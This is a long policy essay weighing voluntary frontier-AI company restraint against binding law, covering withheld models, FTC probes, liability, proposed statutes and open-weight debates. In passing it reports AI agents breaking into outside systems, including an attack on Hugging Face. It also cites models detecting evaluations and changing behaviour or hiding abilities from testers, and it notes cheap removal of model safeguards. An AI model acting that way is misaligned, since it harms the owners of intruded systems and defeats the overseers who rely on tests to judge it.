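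It also matters who decides whether to enforce. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, says that the agency now follows the president's wishes and that social media companies' earlier self-policing failed (ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026)). Cato, from the other side of politics, worries that without defined limits on sanctions, the executive could punish companies with little justification. The best reply to Khan is that the FTC is not the only enforcer, because the states have almost identical laws against deceptive practices, as Kelley Drye notes.

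### The FTC's investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the AI industry, including Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to analyse safety incidents. The FTC had begun looking into AI companies before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of about 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). An FTC spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name the companies.

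By 4 November the FTC had not announced formal action against either company or a date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The investigation shows that existing law can force companies to hand over documents they would otherwise keep private. It has not yet shown that a broken safety promise leads to a penalty. It also started before the accord, so it does not test whether the accord is enforceable.

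### Courts, customers and insurers

The threat of lawsuits may restrain companies that the FTC never pursues. On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. Ferguson has argued that developers, not their AI agents, should be held responsible for what the agents do. Cato adds that audits would help a court distinguish recklessness from an accident. In time, judges might treat the accord's controls as the normal standard of care, even for companies that never signed it. But Cato concedes that the courts would have to decide this, which could take a while.

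Existing law also has gaps. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, applies only when a person accesses a computer intentionally. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are therefore poorly suited to break-ins by AI agents. Victims may do better with negligence or product liability claims, which generally do not require intent. But a company cannot pay damages beyond its assets and insurance. Liability is likely to work better against frequent, moderate harms than against the rare catastrophes that people fear most from frontier models.

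Investors and customers can react sooner. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, it warned investors that the FTC investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. That risk gives the company a financial reason to avoid another incident. But investors and customers can react only to incidents they know about. PYMNTS reported that some of the organisations whose systems the models entered never noticed, and Infobae cites a report that Anthropic and OpenAI delayed disclosing some incidents.

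Insurers could in principle add steady pressure by charging careless developers more or refusing to cover them. To set those terms, they need some idea of how often accidents will happen, how much they will cost and whether the developer will have to pay. Frontier AI has a short record of accidents, and courts haven't settled who pays when an AI agent breaks into somebody else's system. Insurers therefore depend on legal rules, even though insurance is supposed to make those rules unnecessary.

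## The case that only law will do

Most people who want binding rules think Anthropic was right to hold back Mythos Preview, but it bothers them that the choice was Anthropic's to make. They have several reasons, which support different kinds of law.

### The next developer may choose differently

Anthropic's decision did nothing to stop another company from releasing a similar model to everyone. *After Mythos*, an article by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that little would compel the next developer to show the same restraint. This justifies a law only if a less careful developer reaches the same capability and the law can stop that developer.

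Other developers were always likely to catch up. ARI points out that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. Its skill at hacking came from general improvements that competitors were also pursuing. Within five months, OpenAI had a model that it rated Critical for cybersecurity.

It is harder to say whether one developer will be less careful than the others. ARI cites GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity and then allegedly released without some of the safeguards that this rating required. The allegation depends on how one reads OpenAI's framework, and OpenAI did later restrict Astra's cyber capabilities. Just Security also raises the concern that a developer might publish its model's weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025.

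A US law may not reach such a developer. ARI concedes that capabilities also spread through published research, open weights and unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Just Security proposes that governments use their hold over the supply of advanced chips, which come from a handful of firms. They could require a licence for large training runs, or give developers access to enough computing power only after a risk assessment. Just Security accepts that this would only delay the spread, because technology eventually gets past any such chokepoint. The case for a law covering the leading American companies is therefore much stronger than the case that a law would contain the danger worldwide.

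### Who should decide, even when the company decides well

Even if every developer were as careful as Anthropic, the people who depend on the hospitals and power grids at risk would have no say in how much risk is acceptable. Their position would be similar to that of a tenant whose landlord can evict her at any moment. She depends on his kindness even if he never evicts her.

Tony Rost of the Superintelligence Governance Institute makes this idea one of six tests in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). He applied the tests to six arrangements, including the EU's AI Act, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules for medical devices that use AI, and the voluntary commitments of frontier AI companies. He rated each arrangement on each test as strong, adequate, strained or failing. "Strained" means the arrangement partly meets the requirement but needs reform, and "failing"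 means no working mechanism meets it.

| What Rost asked | Company commitments | EU AI Act | FDA device rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: do those bound by decisions get reasons they could reasonably accept? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Accountability: must the decision-maker disclose its conduct, justify it to an independent body and face consequences? | Failing | Strained | Strong |
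| Corrigibility: can outsiders correct or halt the system? | Strained | Adequate | Strong |
| Non-domination: can the people affected contest decisions? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Subsidiarity: does authority lie at the lowest level that can use it effectively? | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Resilience: does oversight survive the failure of one part? | Failing | Adequate | Strained |

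Company commitments failed four of the six tests, the worst result of any arrangement. On accountability, Rost cites Anthropic's May 2025 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Outside observers thought the changes weakened the policy, but no external body could demand a justification or impose a penalty.

These ratings are one person's judgement, using a framework he designed, and he offers them as hypotheses for other raters to test. Of the arrangements he compares, the companies have both the weakest institutions and the most capable AI, so we cannot tell from the ratings which causes the failures. His finding that companies face no outside scrutiny is slightly out of date, since the FTC has demanded documents from two of them and the accord promises external auditors, though neither lets the public contest a release.

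The ratings support a more modest case for law than the headline result suggests. The AI Act rated one step higher than company commitments on five of the tests and two steps higher on resilience. Rost found that the Act leaves much of the assessment of high-risk systems to their providers, and that many EU countries were late in appointing its enforcement authorities. The FDA rated much higher on accountability, but it has decades of experience and mostly reviews narrow systems that its staff can understand.

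*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides some evidence that the public would rather have governments in charge. In its experiment, people in seven countries compared possible designs for AI rules and, on average, preferred government authority to private authority. However, they had no clear preference about AI in the workplace, and Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation. The experiment asked about uses of AI such as policing, so it provides little direct evidence about who the public thinks should approve a frontier model.

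Legislators often argue from distrust instead. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Nvidia's conduct showed why Congress must pass laws, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Nvidia is a chipmaker under scrutiny over its dealings with China, so its conduct is weak evidence about how AI developers release models. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups cited more relevant evidence from the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts. They asked for government safety standards and mandatory independent audits, because voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Distrust makes a law more urgent, but the argument about who should decide would still apply if every company were trustworthy.

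### People who are harmed need a remedy

A careful release can still cause harm. Suppose someone gets into a restricted model with a stolen password and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The restriction made the attack less likely, but it does not compensate the hospital, which may have no contract with the developer.

The argument for a new law here is that existing law may not compensate such a victim, partly because of the gaps in hacking law. One of the December proposals, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That would help if a model broke into the hospital by itself, but it might not if a human thief directed the attack, because the thief would have intended the action even though the developer did not.

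This argument supports a liability law but does not by itself justify letting an agency approve releases. Liability works badly for the worst disasters, so the people who fear such disasters most want someone to be able to stop a release beforehand.

### A power to pause releases

Just Security recommends giving a regulator, either the FTC or a new agency, the power to keep a finished model from broad release. Congress would define in advance how much harm is too much, and developers could still train and refine models without interference. Just Security compares this to bank stress tests, in which a supervisor checks whether a bank could survive a crisis.

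Just Security takes its threshold from California's law, which uses foreseeable harm of 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage but requires only reporting. A threshold based on harm avoids critics' objection to SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, that training compute was a poor proxy for risk. But compute is easy to count before a release, whereas the developer and the regulator may disagree when they forecast whether a model will contribute to 50 deaths.

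Critics also said that SB 1047's "kill switch" requirement would discourage open-source development, because a developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. According to Just Security, a power that regulators could use only before release would likely avoid this concern. Developers would no longer have that impossible duty, but regulators could still stop them from publishing their weights, so open-source developers would probably keep objecting.

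The proposed power would not have affected Anthropic's decision in April, because the company did not want to make Mythos Preview broadly available. It would first have mattered in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. The proposal is mainly aimed at a future developer that wants to release a dangerous model.

ARI would put more of the work on the developer, who would write what engineers in aviation and energy call a safety case. In it, the developer explains why a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, gives the evidence, and states its assumptions and what it still does not know. An independent evaluator can then challenge a specific claim instead of having to find every danger alone.

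Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a framework that would require any AI company valued at $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress and renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. The framework does not yet define an "AI company".

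### What opponents reply

A regulator may be unable to judge a frontier model. Britain's AI Security Institute has probably done more to evaluate such models than any other public body. Rost reports that models already match experts with over ten years' experience on some cybersecurity tasks. Models can also detect when they are being tested, with up to 80 per cent accuracy, and change their behaviour. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Rost therefore calls mandatory evaluation "necessary but not sufficient".

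Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee. She meant this as a reason for regulation, but opponents of regulation can cite it too. The difficulty should also reduce confidence in the companies' own judgement, since a model that hides an ability from a government tester may also hide it from its developer. The developer has more time with the model and better access to it, but a law could narrow that advantage by giving outside evaluators the same access.

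Opponents also say that a bad rule can be worse than none. Thomas Lyon, an economist who studies why companies restrain themselves, writes in Regulation's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003) that politics often produces inflexible rules that cost more than necessary. Supporters of regulation worry about bad rules too. In September senators were negotiating a bill that would have overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If the federal standard were weaker than the state laws it replaced, Americans would have less protection. The letter from ARI and its allies asked Congress to set a minimum that states could exceed. The risk of a bad rule is a good reason to read a bill closely, but it doesn't show that every possible bill would do worse than the companies on their own.

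Finally, a legal mandate does not ensure a good decision. The EU requires developers to reduce systemic risks, but Just Security notes that the law does not specify by how much or how to measure the reduction, so companies still largely decide for themselves. An agency with more power could approve a dangerous model, and its approval might make customers less careful. This weakens the next-developer argument, which depends on officials stopping the right releases. It does less to weaken the argument about who should decide, because voters and courts can at least remove or overrule officials who get it wrong.

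### Whether visible restraint weakens the demand for law

If companies' restraint persuades people that the problem is under control, it could prevent a law that would make restraint compulsory. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of this effect. In the model, the public must spend time and money to get a law passed, so companies can avoid one by voluntarily doing just enough to make campaigning for more seem not worthwhile.

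Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would be worth 10 to the public and the campaign for it would cost 4, leaving a gain of 6. If companies voluntarily provided restraint worth 6, the public would gain nothing more by campaigning, and the companies would avoid the stricter law. If organising became easier and the campaign cost only 1, companies would have to offer restraint worth 9. If it cost more than 10, nobody would campaign and companies would not need to offer anything. How much companies regulate themselves therefore depends on how credible the threat of a law is.

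Maxwell and colleagues tested this on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat. Companies reduced their releases as membership rose.

In this model, self-regulation need not hurt the public, which gets 6 either way. Lyon adds that citizens can still campaign later if companies do too little. That is less reassuring for frontier AI, because a new law can reduce next year's pollution but cannot recall model weights that a developer has already published.

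Restraint by one company can instead lead to stricter regulation. In his Regulation article, Lyon contrasts the chemical industry's joint safety programme after the Bhopal disaster, which aimed to forestall regulation, with DuPont's decision in 1988 to stop making ozone-destroying CFCs. DuPont's pledge suggested to governments that a phase-out was affordable, and in 1990 they tightened the Montreal Protocol to require one. DuPont gained the most because it led in making substitutes. The Protocol dated from 1987, so in Lyon's account the voluntary action came after the original treaty, whereas Karpf places it before.

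Experiments support the distinction between one company and a whole industry. For *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz told voters, activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes. Even fairly modest programmes reduced all three groups' support for strict regulation, most of all when every company in the industry took part.

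### The order of events in 2026

Demand for law grew after April, when it should have fallen if visible restraint simply reduced it. Trump issued an executive order in June. On 23 July, Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described a proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a model in certain emergencies. By mid-September, senators were debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were also pressing for a vote on their own bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Six companies signed the accord on 29 September. By early December,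 Congress had three serious proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, and Hashim and colleagues called the two new ones the strongest so far.

The April decision was unlikely to forestall a law, because only one company made it. Anthropic also had to explain why it was withholding the model, which told the public about a new danger. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that people who see AI as a high risk support regulation more, but found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. If these associations are causal, a company that withholds a model because it is dangerous may increase demand for law even as it earns people's trust.

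The accord fits the model better. Leading companies acted together two weeks after reports that the Senate was considering binding duties, which is when the model predicts such offers. But the government sponsored the accord, and Lyon argues that US government-sponsored programmes usually appear when there is no serious threat of regulation. President Clinton, for example, turned to voluntary climate programmes in 1993 after his energy tax failed. In September 2026 the companies faced both a threat from the Senate and a president who preferred self-policing, so we cannot tell from the dates alone whether they signed to avoid a law or because Trump wanted an alternative to one.

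The December bills also do not prove that the accord failed to reduce demand for legislation. Models had broken into outside systems over the summer, and Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Any of these could have led to stronger bills despite the accord, and nobody can observe what Congress would have done without it.

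The lack of a federal statute is equally ambiguous. Tam notes in *United States*, an overview of the emerging rules, that none of the mandatory proposals had become law by late November. The companies may have forestalled a statute, but Congress was slow on AI before Mythos existed, and AP reports that lawmakers still disagree about whether federal rules should override state ones. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* quotes Senator John Hickenlooper, who wants mandatory third-party evaluation, complaining of "a perception that we haven't done anything" in the three years since Democrats formed a working group on AI.

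The new Congress will be a better test because it convenes in January, just after the accord's deadline for the companies to hire auditors. If lawmakers who wanted mandatory audits stop pursuing them because the companies now have voluntary ones, that would be much more direct evidence that self-regulation had forestalled a law.

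## The case for turning company practice into law

Several companies that restrict their models also want Congress to regulate them. They treat today's voluntary precautions as a stopgap and a first draft of rules that every frontier developer would have to follow.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains why his company had not asked for this sooner. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, it was unclear which dangers would appear first or how to test for them, so a detailed law could have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic supported disclosure laws instead, expecting them to produce evidence for better-targeted rules. Amodei thinks that evidence now exists, and his main example is Mythos Preview.

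Parts of Anthropic's proposal would make its current practices mandatory. The Advanced AI Framework that accompanied the essay would require large developers to publish a safety framework, a system card for each significantly more capable general release, and a risk report every six months (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic already publishes all three kinds of document. Developers would still choose which outsiders receive a model with reduced safeguards, but the law would require those recipients to keep it secure, a condition similar to the one Anthropic set for its Glasswing partners.

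OpenAI favors a route it calls "reverse federalism", in which states first try out similar laws and Congress then adopts what they have in common. Some evidence suggests this is politically realistic. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found that modest bills mirroring industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. But legislators may have passed the modest bills because companies objected to them less, so their passage is weak evidence that industry practice is good enough.

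### Four designs compared

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a personal proposal on 14 July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices US brokerage firms under federal supervision and is funded by them. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, developers could deploy a frontier model in the US only if it passed. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

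Google's official position is milder. Its June white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, also suggests an industry-funded body under federal oversight, but Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, says the body would set standards and verify voluntary audits.

Amodei prefers regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks.

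OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, proposed requiring the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. Chris Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), published on 9 September, asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* called this a reversal. That is partly true. OpenAI now backed four California bills, including some it had lobbied against, but on federal law Lehane referred readers back to the June proposal.

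| | Hassabis | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | An independent evaluator, perhaps later a government agency | CAISI; private auditors check compliance every year | Audit firms, with the new body verifying their work |
| Who can block a release | Nobody at first; later a model must pass to enter the US market | A government agency, possibly only through a court | Nobody outside the company | Nobody has a general power to block; developers certify themselves |
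| Who pays | Mostly industry | Undecided; options include public money and a common industry fund | Congress funds CAISI; developers hire the auditors | Industry |
| Who is covered | Any model above set benchmark scores, from any country, open or closed | Developers of models trained with over 10<sup>25</sup> operations that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development | A "handful" of well-resourced laboratories; no figure given | Developers of frontier models |
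| When it becomes mandatory | When the tests have proved effective; no date | Outside evaluation within six months of the law's enactment | When CAISI has the skills and capacity; no date | Audits stay voluntary |

Only Anthropic gives a deadline for outside testing. Under the Hassabis and OpenAI designs, somebody must first decide that the tests or the testers are ready, and neither design specifies who. In her markup of OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) expects the necessary methods and institutions to take years to build. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws once a federal framework exists, and Khan worries that this could happen immediately, leaving nothing working in their place. Anthropic would accept an override only if the federal regime were at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.

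Other companies' views differ more. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared five companies' positions in November. Microsoft's 2023 proposal would have a regulator license both the most capable models and the data centres that train them. Meta rejects review before release, arguing that the US could lose its lead through even a month's delay. It would instead share partly trained models and technical staff with the government.

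### Why a company would want its rivals bound

Suppose two companies each have a model that needs three more months of testing. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other. If only one waits, it loses customers to its rival, some of them permanently. Both companies may prefer to wait and still release early, because neither can rely on the other to wait. A rule that binds both solves this problem, and a careful company gains more from it than a careless one because it would have paid for the testing anyway. When Anthropic endorsed California's frontier AI law, SB 53, it likewise wanted competitors to face the same mandatory disclosure rules.

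A voluntary government review has the same weakness, because a company that submits its model may face a delay that a rival avoids by staying out. In late July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the US government was close to finishing a framework for such reviews, amid doubts about whether it would really be voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic both propose federal requirements that would also cover their frontier competitors, but they disagree about what should happen to a model that does badly.

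Companies also want government action to be predictable. When the export-control order forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, the company complained that the negotiation to restore it had no rules or established procedure, according to TechCentral. A published test would make such episodes less likely, but TechCentral notes that Hassabis's proposed body would leave the government's export-control powers intact.

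Companies also have commercial motives for supporting regulation. Lehane argues that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. He had told Axios (2026) in May that AI companies need light regulation and government contracts. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may prefer settled rules to sudden orders. A company might also want to raise costs for smaller competitors. Since a company afraid of the risks and one trying to hurt its competitors could both ask for mandatory testing, the details of their proposals are better evidence of their motives than the reasons they give.

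### Whether incumbents would write rules that suit them

NDTV reported that critics close to the White House accuse the companies of seeking the kind of "moat" that Ferguson warned about. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei would face the same accusation on the day he published his essay. More specifically, Khan says audits and pre-release evaluations could act as a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it becomes able to compete at the frontier. Whether the start-up could afford them depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for the tests, and OpenAI's blueprint specifies neither.

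The claim that small developers would suffer is weak if the law uses Anthropic's published thresholds. A start-up that earns $50 million a year and spends $300 million on research would be exempt, however much computing power it used for training. A company that has to comply because it spends more than $1 billion a year on research can probably afford an evaluator. But the thresholds would also exempt a company that earns $400 million and spends $900 million on research, and such a company might well be able to build a dangerous model.

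Hassabis's test has no such gap, since it depends on what the model can do. He says non-frontier models from start-ups and universities would be exempt, but a twenty-person company whose model scored high enough would have to submit it. He also wants the body to update its thresholds as models improve. If it raised them along with the frontier, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would eventually count as ordinary and need no review, even though it could attack old software just as well as before.

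Incumbents could gain more from influencing the tests than from the thresholds. The companies have much of the expertise, so OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with them, and Hassabis would consult them on the first tests. Khan thinks this influence could outlast any statute. Even if Congress wrote a neutral law against releasing dangerous models, the people who choose the benchmark would in practice decide which models are dangerous. She also observes that OpenAI's focus on catastrophes leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud, which most AI regulation covers and which impose steady costs on a company with products to sell. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* makes a similar complaint about Google. A narrow focus is reasonable for a law about withholding dangerous models, as long as Congress does not treat the law as a complete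 AI policy.

None of these designs is law, so the evidence for regulatory capture is limited to incentives and draft text. It suggests that incumbents are more likely to get rules they can easily accept than rules that drive start-ups out of business. OpenAI's proposal would exempt small developers but also let OpenAI release a model over the evaluator's objections.

Defenders of these proposals have several answers. Hassabis wants independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board, and TechCentral reports that independent members would form a majority. The board would still depend on industry for most of its money. Hassabis also wants the body to develop its own secret tests, so that companies cannot train their models to pass them. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want rulemaking to include representatives of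 civil society and of the creators and users whom AI affects.

To address the funding problem, Anthropic proposes paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning the best ones to developers at random, at least in high-stakes cases, which would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. Khan suggests that the government could do the testing itself, since there are only about five frontier companies. That would avoid having auditors paid by the companies they audit. But the government would have to recruit people from those same companies, many of whom might expect to go back, so she also wants rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. US administrative law generally requires agencies to publish proposed binding rules and answer objections before adopting them. If thresholds were set this way, smaller developers would at least have a chance to object.

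### Who has the last word

Some critics say these designs leave the final decision with the companies, and OpenAI's does. Pielemeier and colleagues write that OpenAI does not address whether CAISI should be able to halt a release, but the June blueprint explicitly rules this out. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment among OpenAI's demands, but in Lehane's text, OpenAI introduced the gate for Astra before using it more widely inside the company.

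Suppose Congress gave CAISI 60 days to evaluate a model (the blueprint does not specify a number). If CAISI found on day 50 that the model could help someone make a dangerous virus, the company would have to disclose the finding and explain its response, but could still release the model. If CAISI had not finished by day 60, the company could release it without penalty. Khan points out that the requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI was busiest. The company might be liable afterwards, but that is little use against a catastrophe.

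OpenAI's approach avoids giving one government office a veto over every release, and Khan accepts that this has value. An administration could abuse such a veto to punish a company it disliked. Anthropic's options for limiting such abuse include making the agency go to court and letting it act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. Under the second limit, the agency could not act on its own judgement of how dangerous a model is, so a great deal would depend on the evaluator.

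The framework is also less strict than Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests. The FAA certifies an aircraft design before airlines can fly passengers in it. Anthropic's possible remedies are fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Read literally, these remedies would punish a dangerous first release or cut it short, but would not necessarily prevent it. Hassabis's mandatory stage is stricter, because a model that failed could not enter the US market at all, but until that stage begins, his plan relies on companies to cooperate. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, told TechCentral's readers that comparable international standards bodies worked because breaking their rules carried real penalties.

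Zexun Wang makes a broader criticism in *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026), accusing Amodei and Anthropic of favouring "frontier-provider sovereignty", in which the developer holds the decisive power because it knows the model best, even though others bear the consequences. This description fits Anthropic's own safety framework, under which the company decides, but not Amodei's essay, in which he asks for the government to have the power to overrule the company.

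Wang works at a technology company and recommends a control system from his own earlier work. He would give the organisation using the AI the final say over each important action. A hospital could then stop a model from changing patient records, but it could not stop an attacker elsewhere from using the same model against it. Wang accepts that decisions about releasing dangerous capabilities have to be made before a model reaches the organisations that use it.

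## The case for wide access, and whether limits contain the danger

Supporters of voluntary company limits and supporters of binding law mostly agree that someone should keep the most dangerous models from the general public. Others think this does more harm than good, because attackers will find capable models elsewhere while ordinary defenders go without. This objection applies to a licensing law as much as to a company's decision to restrict release, since either could shut out the same people.

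### Who goes without

JPMorganChase had access to Mythos Preview from the start, and Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and other large American banks soon began testing it at the urging of US officials. European banks had no access, although they run many of the operating systems and browsers in which the model was finding flaws. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic for limiting access, but the ECB still required the banks it supervises to show how they would defend against AI-driven attacks. The French company Mistral responded to the banks' exclusion by starting work on its own model.

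Hugging Face had a more urgent version of this problem in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked it. Safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests for help with the investigation, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An investigator and an attacker may well ask a model for the same thing. Vetting can tell them apart, but only if the victim has already joined the programme or can join within hours. Anthropic aims to answer applicants to its Defense Access tier, which opened in October, within two days, while the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days.

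Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.2, has drawn a general argument from such cases. Its founder, Tang Jie, wrote in an internal memo that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. The Next Web's *Zhipu's founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* notes that Zhipu has spread around the world because its models are free, so Tang benefits from the policy he recommends. But people who do not share that interest have also objected to restrictions. When Washington restricted a frontier model, 100 cybersecurity experts signed an open letter arguing that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers.

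Tang argues that outsiders can inspect an open model. This is partly true, since Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says some of its own safety research needs access to weights. Tang also argues that many people can use an open model to inspect other software. Zhipu claims that its models have found more than 2,400 software flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and it offers free scans to open-source projects.

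Restricting releases also affects who holds power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 per cent. Only 30 countries have public cloud centres with the chips that AI needs. Most governments cannot train a frontier model, so they can either download one or rent access from a foreign company that may cut them off. TechCentral raises the same concern about African countries, which would have no say in the American body that Hassabis proposes. In Britain, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that a ban on Chinese open models would most hurt firms that cannot afford models from the largest American labs.

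Gomes, who does not want companies to publish everything, argues that restriction without a supervised alternative moves the risk to places where it is harder to see, as people turn to forbidden tools, smuggled chips or providers outside Western rules. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of export-controlled chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using banned AI tools. These examples show that people get round restrictions, but not that the total danger rose, because an employee's secret chatbot account may do much less harm than a hacking model that anyone can download.

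Gomes would put the controls in the chips. New chips would keep tamper-resistant records of large training runs and check in regularly with an authority, and the most capable models would run only as registered copies. The last rule is surprising in a defence of openness, since a model that nobody can copy without permission is not open in the way Zhipu's are. The scheme also depends on hardware that mostly does not exist yet, and Gomes accepts that older chips would stay in use for years. In the meantime, he thinks monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more activity where somebody can audit it. Project Glasswing gave its members something similar, so his argument works better as a criticism of how few organisations it admitted than of the decision to vet them.

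Downloading a model does not end a country's dependence either. Rakuten built the model it launched as Japan's largest on a DeepSeek model, and Singapore's flagship model uses Alibaba's Qwen, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. China cannot take back the versions that other countries already have, but it could stop supplying new ones.

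### What nobody can take back

Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* explains that taking down published weights achieves almost nothing, because copies remain online. A company that restricts a model too tightly can let more people in the following month, but it has no equivalent way to correct the release of weights that turn out to be dangerous.

Toh and Jain accept most of the benefits that advocates claim for open weights, including privacy, independent research and less reliance on a few suppliers. They would therefore let anyone download models meant for learning, and increase the checks on models for research and development as these become more capable. They would rule out downloads altogether only for frontier models, which vetted organisations would use on the provider's servers, with identity checks and logs.

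One reason for the strict top tier is that a safety test covers only the version tested. Others can remove a downloaded model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars and republish it, and nobody has to test the result. Gomes objects that people can remove closed models' safeguards too. Researchers did this to one OpenAI model for less than 20 cents, using a service that lets customers retrain it. Toh and Jain answer that a provider can detect this on its own servers and cut the customer off. That seems right, though it depends on the provider noticing.

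Tang's own company accepted part of the case for limits. On 14 August it announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks and let selected security partners test the model first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks is enough to find and warn some of the organisations at risk, but it leaves them little time to repair anything.

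By November other Chinese developers had gone further. Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of theirs. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, connect these decisions with draft government rules. They also report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The draft rules would restrict exports of the most advanced models, according to Shivam (2026) in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. One of their technical thresholds is two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is above that threshold, with 2.8 trillion.

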